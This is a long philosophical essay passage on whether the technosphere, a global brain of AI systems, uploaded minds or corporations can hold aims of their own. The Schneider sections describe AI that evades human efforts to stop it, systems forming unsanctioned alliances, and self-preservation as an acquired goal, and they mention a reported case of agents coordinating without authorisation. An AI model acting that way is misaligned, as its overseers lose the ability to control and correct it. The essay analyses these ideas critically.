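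Haff replies that physical necessity limits what humanitarian principles can achieve. That is true, but someone still has to show that a particular plan exceeds those limits. Haff's rules are too general to show this, and he says himself that they constrain behaviour without predicting it. *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, a post on an Oregon State University blog, draws the opposite lesson from the damage technology does. It concedes that managing the whole system seems arrogant, but argues that people are responsible for trying and that AI and digitised data will help.

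Haff also proposes a compromise that is hard to reconcile with his own rules. People would support greater energy use, and the technosphere would allow that energy to go to medicine or to removing carbon from the air. But under his rule of reciprocity, nobody can bargain with the technosphere, so people would have to persuade legislators, companies and voters instead. That makes the compromise an ordinary energy policy, and people who could carry it out would have more influence than Haff allows them.

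### Evidence for a global superorganism

Kevin Kelly, a writer long associated with *Wired* magazine, calls technology as a whole the "technium". In *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, Kelly (2007) described it as a dominant force in culture and complained that there was no good theory of it. In his book *What Technology Wants* (2010), he says that the technium wants things, by which he means that it has tendencies, as a plant tends to grow towards light, and not conscious plans.

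Part of Kelly's evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Kelly infers that technology follows a course that no individual inventor decides. This is plausible, but technology could follow such a course without having a goal. The telephone would probably have arrived without Bell, but it would still have needed somebody who wanted to send speech along a wire.

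His earlier essay is more useful here because it proposes observations that could support or undermine the claim. *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* (Kelly, 2008) suggests that all the computers connected online form a superorganism, which Kelly calls the One Machine. He thought it used 5 per cent of the world's electricity and was growing by 66 per cent a year, or doubling about every 16 months. He expected it to pass through four stages and believed it had completed the first two and was entering the third.

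| Stage | What Kelly expected people to observe |
|---|---|
| Manufactured superorganism | Continued growth, data flows that follow daily patterns of use, and energy use per kilogram close to that of living things |
| Autonomous | More feedback loops that stabilise traffic, more automatic traffic management, and more bursts of activity at every time scale |
| Autonomous and smart | More languages, better answers, more money handled, and a network that is harder to turn off |
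| Autonomous and conscious | A map of itself that helps to control it, and a sense of what is other than itself |

Few people would dispute the first stage, which Kelly calls almost trivial. His metabolic comparison adds little support for it. He reports that efficient servers in 2005 used 11 watts per kilogram, while the cells of an organism at rest use 1 to 10. An electric kettle uses about 2,000 watts per kilogram, so power use similar to that of cells is weak evidence of life.

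For the second stage, Kelly would accept a system's self-repair, self-defence or control over its own goals as evidence of some autonomy. He mentions attacks in which up to a million hijacked computers flood a target with messages, but a master computer directs them. He also notes that internet traffic comes in bursts, whether measured over seconds or hours. Old telephone calls came at random around a steady average, so busy and quiet moments evened out over longer periods. Kelly thought the change might indicate self-government, but a few very long downloads among many short ones can produce the same pattern.

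Feedback in internet traffic is better evidence. In a simplified version of the usual rule, each computer raises its sending rate a little at a time and halves it when the network becomes congested. Suppose two computers share a link with a capacity of 100 units, and one sends 80 while the other sends 20. Both halve their rates, to 40 and 10, and then raise them at the same pace until the link is full again, at 65 and 35. The next round ends at 57.5 and 42.5. The gap halves each round, from 60 to 30 to 15, although neither computer receives information about the other's rate.

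Equal sharing is therefore a control goal of the network that none of its machines measures or aims at separately. But engineers chose the rule in the 1980s, after congestion had nearly halted parts of the early internet, and they could change it. Equal sharing also has nothing to do with whether the internet survives or grows. Kelly is right that a network can regulate itself, but this example doesn't show that it has a purpose apart from its designers'.

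At the third stage, Kelly writes as if the whole system had a goal. He looks for a system that behaves like a clever rat, which finds energy, gathers resources and resists attempts to kill it. He groups the cloud services of Google, Amazon and others under the name "el Goog", and says that it builds power plants where energy is cheap, attracts clever employees and takes in investors' money. But the managers of separate companies made these decisions, often to beat one another. Kelly attributes the decisions to the cloud as a whole, which is how he arrives at a goal for it.

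Kelly's predictions for this stage have done well, since online systems handle more languages and answer more questions than they did in 2008. But ordinary competition between companies would also lead us to expect this. If competition and a superorganism predict these results equally well, the results don't favor either explanation. To favor the superorganism, Kelly would need a case in which the cloud obtained something that no company, customer or government wanted it to have.

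In a reply to Kelly's essay, Nova Spivack, who founded a website for sharing links, pointed out that crowds can do intelligent things without a unified sense of identity or purpose, as Kelly reports in The Technium's *The Ninth Transition of Evolution*. Kelly later widened the system to include people. Long Now Foundation's *Technium Unbound*, which announces a talk by him, counts six billion human minds as part of the superorganism, along with the phones and cables. Intelligence is easy to find in a system defined this way, because the people in it are already intelligent.

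For the fourth stage, Kelly doubts that a test designed to detect humanlike thought would work. He suggests looking for a distributed map that the network keeps of itself, then disturbing that map to see whether the rest of the network is affected. The internet might already have passed that test. Its routers constantly update tables of the addresses they can reach and the paths to them. In February 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company sent out a false route to YouTube, other networks adopted it, and much of the world lost access to the site for about two hours. Nobody took this as a sign of consciousness. Kelly also asks for a sense of otherness, but he doesn't say how to observe it.

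### A global brain, leashed or autonomous

Kelly wrote before chatbots could hold a conversation on almost any subject. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, brings them into a more formal version of the idea. Her Global Brain Argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent". It may be superintelligent, which means better than people at everything, or a savant, which means far better at some things and worse at others.
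2. One or more hyperintelligent systems form a global brain, with an integrated, worldwide presence on the internet, and include or cooperate with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes in this system, sending it information and receiving feedback from it.
4. If all this happens, these people become part of a global brain.

She concludes that people who are "wired in" become part of a global brain. She thinks the first and third premises are already true. Language models can write ten pages in seconds but also make things up, so they count as savants. A humidity sensor that only sends readings is a one-way node, while a social media user is a two-way node, because the user's behaviour affects what the algorithm shows next and the algorithm affects the user. A phone is enough to connect someone in this way, so her argument needs neither brain implants nor uploading, which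 she doubts will work.

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. A newspaper and a reader exchange feedback when the paper influences the reader's opinions and the reader writes to it, but we wouldn't usually call the reader part of the newspaper. Schneider doesn't say how close the exchange has to be. She does allow that a person might be a node in the network without the network being part of that person's mind.

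She also concludes nothing about goals. Her definition covers both a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, and an autonomous one, which makes decisions, forms goals and acts on them, perhaps against its owners' wishes. Someone could therefore accept her whole argument and believe only that a company such as Alphabet, Google's owner, will run a worldwide system of which its users are parts. The goals would then belong to the company or to the people who manage it.

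Schneider calls the autonomous kind "agential", in a thin sense that she takes from work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Such a system can operate without constant oversight, adapt to threats and get round human efforts to stop it. It needs no free will, beliefs or desires. A computer worm that spreads by itself and evades removal would nearly meet this standard. But under her definition, the autonomous kind also frames goals, which a worm doesn't do. Evidence that nobody can stop a system therefore supports calling it agential only in the thin sense.

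Schneider is most concerned about what she and Kyle Kilian call the megasystem control problem. Developers train and test their own AI systems, but these systems will interact with those of rival companies and governments, and no one has authority over the result. She compares a single developer's efforts to studying one bird in order to explain a flock. She fears that the systems could form alliances, or merge into something with harmful behaviour that none of its makers intended.

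As evidence that new behaviour can emerge, she cites an OpenAI experiment in which teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek and learned, without being taught, to gather objects around them and use them against the other team. But the researchers had rewarded one team for hiding and the other for finding. The agents found new means to goals they already had, so the experiment doesn't show that a group of agents can form a goal of its own.

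Interacting programs can also run out of control without any common goal. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers' programs on Amazon had raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.268, so about 52 rounds would take a price from $100 to $23 million. Neither seller wanted this, and the pair of programs wasn't aiming at it either, because neither pricing rule included a target price.

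Schneider moves from the claim that a megasystem with badly aligned parts is hard to control to the claim that it has a goal. She notes that an AI pursuing one goal may acquire others, such as gaining resources or preserving itself. This is a serious argument about a single system that already has a goal. It applies to a megasystem only if the megasystem has a goal too, and conflicting goals among its members don't give it one. The same question arises about the AI agents that coordinated without authorisation in the case that the research organisation METR described in August 2026. Agents that share a goal can work together without the group having a further goal of its own.

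A set of programs could still hold some overall state steady even if none of them represented it and no engineer had chosen it. Schneider's argument doesn't establish this possibility, but the traffic example supports it. To test it, a researcher would have to disturb that state and see whether it recovered. Schneider's "network identification problem" would make this difficult, because one app can serve several networks at once and some of their members may be hidden, so even specialists may not know where a megasystem begins and ends.

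She admits that the second premise is hard to check for a similar reason. Governments may run secret "shadow megasystems" that draw on public ones, and outsiders can't tell how capable or integrated these are. She acknowledges that readers may be frustrated that she won't firmly say her own argument is true. As a compromise, she offers a forecast: if there is no global brain yet, she expects one within five to ten years of January 2025, when she finished the paper, unless something unforeseen happens. Secrecy makes a global brain harder to rule out, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Her forecast would also come true even if the first global brain were a leashed one.

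## The future as the digitising of persons

Haff describes people as parts of the technosphere, and Schneider describes them as nodes in a global brain. On the human-centric view, people could instead become more capable themselves. If they could upload their minds to computers, they might think faster, remember more and outlive their bodies, and they would still decide what happened next.

This view rests on two claims. The first is that the future is worth having because people are there to live it, so the most important change is one that lets people continue. The second is that a person is more like a pattern than a piece of matter, just as a tune is the same tune whether a piano or a computer plays it. People's bodies replace much of their material over the years, and we still consider them the same people. If the pattern is what lasts, another material might be able to carry it.

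In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined a robot surgeon that opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. Once she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the program can move to a new body. Moravec held that a person is the process that goes on in the head and body, whatever carries it out.

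The inventor Ray Kurzweil took a similar view in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He compared a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which keeps its shape although the water is always new. He expected people to add artificial parts to their brains until those parts did most of the thinking, and he thought the resulting civilisation would still be human.

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers (2010) is more cautious. In *The Singularity*, he argued that machines would become far more intelligent than people unless something prevented it. People could then die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or become superintelligent too. He preferred to join the machines as an equal, and thought this would probably mean giving up the biological brain in the long run, because it could not match their speed. That is a good reason to want uploading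 to work, but it doesn't show that uploading is possible.

### How to emulate a brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the idea into a list of engineering problems in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still use their distinction between a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original, and an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to a chosen level of detail.

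A chatbot trained on a woman's diary, for example, might imitate her style convincingly. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would find the memory or report that it was missing.

The work has four stages. Researchers first record the living brain to learn how its neurons behave. They can make active neurons glow and film thousands of them at once, or insert electrodes, which detect every spike (the brief electrical pulse that most neurons use to signal) but usually record fewer cells. The second stage, scanning, destroys the brain. Researchers harden it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. In the third stage, software traces every neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes, producing a connectome, a map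 of which neurons connect to which. Finally, modellers write equations for the cells, adjust the unknown values to fit the recordings, and run the model with a robotic or simulated body.

A common choice for the equations is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps track of one number, the voltage *V*, which leaks away over time and rises with input from other neurons. In a simple version, the voltage at the next step is

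0.9*V* + *I*

where *I* is the input. When *V* reaches a threshold, say 15, the neuron fires and *V* returns to zero. With a steady input of 1, *V* never gets above 10, so the neuron stays silent. With an input of 2, *V* climbs towards 20 and crosses the threshold at the fourteenth step. The connectome tells the modeller which neurons contribute to *I*, and roughly how strongly. It doesn't reveal the threshold or the rate of leakage, or how hunger and experience change them. Electron microscopes also show few of the molecules that determine how strong a connection is. Expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can see the detail, keeps more of that information.

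### How far the work has got

The table below mostly follows Zanichelli and colleagues. The fly neuron count comes from *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), which announced a map of the male fly's nervous system on 3 September 2026. The map has 125 million connections and more neurons than any earlier map. The mouse count comes from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

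| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, in several individuals | About half | Crawl and respond to simple cues in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | More than 166,000 | Complete for a male and a female | Tens of thousands | Predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Roughly 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, correction under way | About 80 per cent of the brain | Reproduce particular circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
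| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | About 1 million | Imitate patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Very small areas, in patients | Test whether computers can handle the scale, with simplified cells |

Research on the worm C. elegans is a reason to be less optimistic about digitising persons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and forty years later no model reproduces everything the worm does. One reason is that the diagram leaves out some of the signals between neurons. In a 2023 experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and others used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what biologists would expect from the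 diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch.

Models of the worm have still improved. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, combines a simple sense of the worm's surroundings with a realistic zigzag crawl. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms that predict the worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. However well they predict, these networks are simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because they learn patterns without copying the causes.

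Efforts to emulate a fly's brain have attracted more publicity. In early March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a combination of existing models of the fly's brain and body. The brain model has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and exchanges signals with the body every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust excites touch neurons in the antennae, activity spreads through the wiring to neurons that trigger grooming in real flies, and the virtual body grooms itself.

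A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon Systems' virtual fly uses only a few of them, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. What the virtual fly sees hardly affects what it does, and the model largely omits learning and hunger.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked for better evidence, such as the pattern of brain activity that a real fly uses to track its heading. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, told the company not to announce an uploaded fly without very good evidence.

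Neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they attached a model of a worm's brain to the body of a virtual fly. Worms have no legs, but after a learning program tuned the layers between brain and body, the fly walked. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is accurate, since the trained layers may be producing it. The reviewers agreed with this warning but wanted controls, such as a version with random wiring instead of the worm's. One noted that a worm's neurons also produce rhythms, so they might have contributed to the walking.

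The experiment weakens some of the results from Eon's fly more than others. Trained controllers produce the fly's walk, so the walk provides little evidence about the brain model. Its decision to groom comes from activity that spreads through the mapped wiring, and nobody trained the brain model to produce it. That is a real success for the connectome, though a small one compared with everything a fly does.

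### What a human brain would need

Cost is one obstacle to mapping a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price will fall towards $1 by 2030, which would bring the total down towards $86 billion. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about 2,000 times as much as a mouse brain would need.

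Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure. Microscopes can take years to map a dead brain, but activity has to be recorded while the brain is alive, and nobody expects to record every neuron in a human brain in the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then apply the findings to larger brains. This could work, but nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation needs. It may have to include non-neuronal cells and the hundreds of chemicals that change how neurons respond.

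Januszewski and Jain say that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". Sandberg and Bostrom had thought it might take decades. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, doubted this. His rough guess was that scientists would more than likely simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, and he allowed another century for the remaining structure and one more for the body and its surroundings. The evidence since then doesn't settle which timetable is more accurate.

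### Would an upload be conscious?

Chalmers sorts uploading by what happens to the original brain. Destructive uploading slices and scans it, as in the stages above. Gradual uploading replaces it piece by piece, perhaps with tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place. Nondestructive uploading would scan a living brain finely enough to copy it, but nobody has a method for this.

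He also discusses reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligence would rebuild a person from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories. The diary example is a good reason to doubt that this would work, because very different brains could have written the same diary. A reconstruction from writings and videos might imitate the person convincingly without recovering them.

Philosophers disagree about whether any upload could be conscious. Some hold that consciousness depends on biology. Others, including Chalmers, hold that it depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and that silicon could therefore do the job of neurons. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

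Chalmers asks us to suppose that devices replace the neurons of a man called Dave one at a time, each doing exactly what the old neuron did. Dave behaves as before and continues to say that he is conscious. If the final, all-silicon Dave has no experience, it must have vanished suddenly or faded gradually. It seems incredible that replacing one neuron could switch it off. If it faded, at some stage Dave might see only in black and white while sincerely describing colours, and he would be badly wrong about his own mind. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Dave stays conscious throughout.

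Someone who thinks consciousness is biological can reply that Dave's words prove little. The new parts do what the old ones did, so he would describe colours whether or not he still saw them. Chalmers accepts that fading is logically possible, though he thinks it would be very strange. His argument makes a conscious upload plausible, but only if the replacements are perfect. It doesn't support the idea that Eon's fly feels anything, because the fly's neurons are crude approximations of real ones.

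### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. If Dave had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same kind of experiences, but Dave would still die if someone shot him and spared the twin. Chalmers concludes that the same organisation isn't enough for someone to be the same person. This is a problem for the simplest version of Moravec's and Kurzweil's view, because the same pattern can exist in two places.

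Suppose that Dave undergoes nondestructive uploading, in which a machine copies his brain without harming it. There are now two people, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the original, with the claim to Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

An optimist can reply that Dave continues as whoever is most closely connected to him, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to someone else. Chalmers thinks it is better to treat the case as fission, as if a surgeon had divided Dave's brain and put each half in a new body. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, held that in such a case both resulting people could preserve what matters in the original person's survival, even though neither is strictly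 identical to him.

Gradual replacement supports the optimist. Suppose that Dave has 1 per cent of his brain replaced each month for 100 months. He seems to survive the first month, and each later change is just as small. If he survives each step, he survives the whole process. A critic can say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly fades out, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might be slowly killing everyone too.

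Chalmers then speeds the process up, from years to hours to seconds. If Dave survives all of these, perhaps he also survives having his whole brain replaced at once. This last step is the weakest, because in gradual replacement each new part joins a working brain and helps to carry Dave's stream of consciousness forward, while in instant replacement nothing does. Similarly, a ship whose owner replaces one plank a year is still the same ship, but a replica built from new planks is a different ship.

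Philosophers were split on a closely related question. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 38 per cent leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed the body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31 per cent towards the view that the person would die.

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who later proposed the Global Brain Argument, objected to both destructive and gradual uploading in "The Metaphysics of Uploading" (2012). As Chalmers reports their argument, destructive uploading would let a person be in Australia at one moment and in the United States the next, without passing through the places in between. Objects don't normally move like that, so the upload is probably a new object. They objected to gradual uploading because a process that preserves the stream of consciousness in one computer could also preserve it in two, and one person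 can't be two people.

Chalmers replies to the argument about location with the example of Yale University. An official decree could move it from one town to another, and for an instant it might even be in both. This shows that some objects can jump between places, but a university is a collective system, and its location depends partly on what people agree to say. Chalmers had noted in 2010 that whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship may be a merely verbal question, while whether a person survives seems to be a deeper one. The question of where a university is could also be merely verbal, so the example doesn't settle the matter for persons.

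His reply about gradual uploading is better. Each new part works with what remains of the brain, so nobody assembles the new system from scratch and then switches it on. Two complete sets of parts could hardly both work with the remaining brain without forming a single system. If the process did end with two people, it would be another case of fission, which is just as puzzling when surgeons divide a biological brain.

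Chalmers also takes seriously the idea that there are no deep facts about survival, only connections between earlier and later people, some of which we happen to care about. Uploading would then be as good as ordinary survival for anyone who came to care about it in the same way. This would make uploading easier to accept, but it would also weaken the human-centric view. If nothing deep connects a person even to the self who wakes up tomorrow, it is harder to say why the continuation of persons should matter so much.

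Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind. The methods that produced the worm and fly connectomes are closer to the destructive kind, because they begin by slicing up a dead brain. Nobody has a working way to replace neurons one by one, as gradual uploading would require.

### Heylighen's answer to Chalmers

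Heylighen made a different objection to Chalmers's paper in "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out" (2012), published in the same journal. He argued that intelligence depends on constant, rich exchange with the outside world through the senses and through action. A program that kept redesigning itself inside a sealed computer would lack this exchange. He concluded that superhuman intelligence would arise only in the network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the global brain.

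Heylighen was responding to Chalmers, whose 2010 paper recommended that, for safety, people first create advanced AI in a virtual world and give it as little outside information as possible. If Heylighen is right about what intelligence needs, this precaution could stunt the AI's intelligence.

Chalmers answered that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put the system in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or emulate its surroundings along with the brain. Heylighen had also suggested that a system without values would improve more and more slowly until it stopped improving. Chalmers found this intriguing, but said Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, so a system with a rich environment would escape the problem.

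This refutes the claim that an upload couldn't be intelligent. An upload with a body, a phone and friends would have everything that Heylighen says a mind needs, and he doesn't object to artificial materials in themselves. Work on the fly also supports this reply, since a brain model can't walk towards food until it has legs and something to taste. The reply creates a problem for Chalmers, though, because a mind in rich contact with the real world is no longer isolated from it. Chalmers could keep the upload in a rich simulated world, but its direct experience would then be limited to whatever its makers had put there.

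Heylighen's positive claim is more convincing than his objection. An upload that learned from millions of other people would be part of the network he describes, and its best ideas would depend on theirs. Chalmers gives no reason to think the upload would be more intelligent than the network around it, but he needs one only if he wants to show that one mind could surpass everyone else without help.

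But depending on a network is different from serving its aims. A scientist relies on libraries, instruments and colleagues but still chooses what to investigate, and an upload could do the same. Some writers, such as the economist Robin Hanson, expect economies of copied minds. Uploads in such an economy would have to accept prices that none of them had set, as people do now.

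## Organised groups as agents with their own aims

Prices in an economy can settle at a level that nobody chose, but particular people adopt a company's budget, under rules that let them commit the company. Defenders of group agents build on this difference. They agree with the systems-centric view that some collectives have aims of their own, but think those aims come from being organised, not from being large, old or complicated.

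### Corporate decisions

The American philosopher Peter French made an early case for this position in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of posts and responsibilities and a set of rules for telling which decisions count as the corporation's own.

French imagined three executives at Gulf Oil who have to decide whether the company will join a uranium cartel. Their subordinates have sent them many reports and legal opinions, each of which has passed through enough hands to dilute its writer's personal motives. The three vote to join. Because company rules give them the authority to settle the matter by voting, it is correct to say both that three people voted and that Gulf Oil decided to join the cartel. One of them may have voted yes to please a superior. That would be his reason but not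 the company's, because the company's reasons have to fit its policies.

On this account, the birth-defects plan that O'Connor and his colleagues favoured in the Bahamas became the polio foundation's aim only when people authorised to commit the foundation adopted it.

Critics replied that companies often don't make decisions as their organisation charts show. A founder may settle a question over dinner and leave the board to approve it a week later. French could say that the approval is what counts, but then the structure mainly formalises an intention that somebody already had. It is also easy to redescribe an act under a set of rules without adding an agent. Under the rules of chess, moving a king and a rook in a certain way counts as castling, but nobody thinks the rules create an extra player.

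French wanted corporations to answer morally for what they do, and some disasters make his view attractive. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List recalls the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the law never assigned anyone as much responsibility as the deaths seemed to call for. Blaming the company would fill that gap, but List accepts that this doesn't prove the company can bear blame, since we can't make a hurricane responsible just because nobody else is. Someone first has to show that the company is an agent. Finding a view that belongs to the company and not to most of the people in it would help to show this.

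### Three directors and two questions

List and Philip Pettit found such views in ordinary votes, and their book *Group Agency* (2011) builds on this finding. Suppose a charity has three directors and a rule that it takes up a disease if, and only if, research could cure it (*p*) and the public would give money to fight it (*q*). Director A believes both, B believes only *p*, and C believes only *q*.

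| | *p*: research could cure it | *q*: the public would give | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majorities accept *p*, accept *q* and reject "*p* and *q*". A charity that means to act on its views needs them to be consistent, so it has to overrule two of its three directors on one of these propositions. It can accept "*p* and *q*" against B and C, reject *p* against A and B, or reject *q* against A and C.

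Pettit named this the discursive dilemma. It began as a puzzle about courts, where most judges may find that there was a valid contract and most may find that the defendant's conduct was a breach, while only a minority finds both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, also give a version in which the group's decision contradicts every member's view. Three workers own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so provided that the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss, but each worker doubts a different condition. If they vote on each condition separately and follow the results, every condition passes by two votes to one and the company buys the device, although all its owners think this is a mistake.

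A group can't avoid the problem by taking one question at a time, because its earlier decisions limit its later ones. List and Pettit describe a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they have to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party also refuses to borrow, it has to make the cuts, even if most members oppose them, or go back on an earlier decision. A crowd doesn't have this problem, because nobody expects it to keep to its earlier positions.

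### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered any rule that turns the members' judgments into a group's judgments, and asked it to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it gives every member the same weight.
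- Systematicity: it treats all propositions alike, so if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

The group's judgments must also be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). No rule can meet all of these conditions for a group of two or more people who judge *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*".

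The charity shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, and *p*, *q* and "not both" are each accepted by two directors. A rule that accepts any proposition with two supporters will accept all three, which are inconsistent. A rule that rejects any proposition with two supporters will reject all three. Completeness then forces it to accept "*p* and *q*", because it has rejected "not both", but "*p* and *q*" implies *p*, which it has also rejected.

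The same argument works for larger boards. If we add two directors, one who believes both propositions and one who believes neither, the three tallies each go up by one and stay equal. The failure is easier to show for boards with an even number of directors, because if half accept "*p* and *q*" and half reject it, the rule has to treat the proposition and its negation alike.

Real groups avoid the theorem's result by dropping one of its conditions. The charity could vote only on *p* and *q* and then accept whatever follows. This violates systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is the most demanding condition, and it works only if the directors agree on which questions come first. It also gives B a reason to lie, because she can stop a project she thinks is a mistake by voting against *p*, which she believes.

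A group can also give up anonymity by letting a chair or a board decide when the votes conflict. Many companies do this, though shareholders can still revolt. Alternatively, the group can leave a question open, which may suit a learned society but doesn't help a charity that has to decide whether to fund the research.

Finally, the members could talk until they can stand in a row with the supporters of each proposition all at one end. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Our three directors can't do this. C disagrees with the other two on *p*, B on *q* and A on "*p* and *q*", so all three would have to stand at one of the row's two ends.

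### Views that depend on members, but not issue by issue

List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members' attitudes and the way it combines them, but that we can't work out the group's attitude on an issue from its members' attitudes on that issue alone. In a second charity, A believes both propositions while B and C believe neither. As in the first charity, A says yes to "*p* and *q*" and B and C say no. But if both charities vote on *p* and *q* separately and accept what follows, the first accepts "*p* and *q*" and the second rejects it, because their directors' views on the separate propositions differ.

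This conclusion is sound but modest. Anyone who knows the procedure and all the directors' views can calculate the charity's view in a few seconds. Bedau's weak emergence is a stricter standard because it rules out such shortcuts. A spreadsheet could also apply the charity's rule to three columns of answers. Its result on an issue would not follow from the answers on that issue alone either, but nobody would call the spreadsheet an agent.

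### Which collectives qualify

List gives three conditions for being an agent, which he and Pettit had set out in their book. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on these states. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. Anything that meets all three conditions has represented aims, whether or not it is conscious.

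List thinks that firms and states qualify, but not the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, nor workers on strike, who act together without forming a new agent. Applied to five kinds of collective, the conditions give these results:

| Collective | Representations | Motivations | Capacity to act | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Accounts and forecasts that the board approves | A strategy and a budget | Staff and contracts | Yes |
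| State | Official statistics, court findings, intelligence reports | Laws, treaties, budgets | Officials, police, armed forces | Yes, when its branches can agree |
| Market | Prices, in a loose sense | None for the market as a body | Only the traders act | No |
| Society | Many opinions and no way to settle on one | Many aims, often opposed | Only its members and organisations act | No |
| The web | Pages that contradict one another | None for the whole | Only its users, firms and programs act | No |

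Society and the web do not qualify as group agents because they have no procedure for forming and correcting a common view. One web page can list a drug as safe while another lists it as dangerous, and both can stay online for years. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, argue over an article's wording and have ways to settle disputes, so their community might be a group agent. W3C might be one too, but neither speaks for the rest of the web.

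The market is a harder case, because trading makes prices consistent with one another. Suppose that a euro buys 1.10 dollars, a dollar buys 150 yen, and a euro buys 160 yen. A trader can turn one euro into 1.10 dollars, then into 165 yen, and then into about 1.03 euros. Traders will repeat this until the three rates agree. The market therefore has something like a consistent set of representations, unlike the three directors. But it never adopts an aim, because the traders each want profits and no procedure turns their separate wishes into a goal for the market as a whole.

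States meet the conditions only some of the time. In March 2019 the British House of Commons rejected the government's deal for leaving the European Union, leaving without a deal, and cancelling the departure as a last resort. Majorities had voted against every option that seemed available, much as majorities in the charity contradict one another. The deadlock ended only after an election that December gave one party a large majority.

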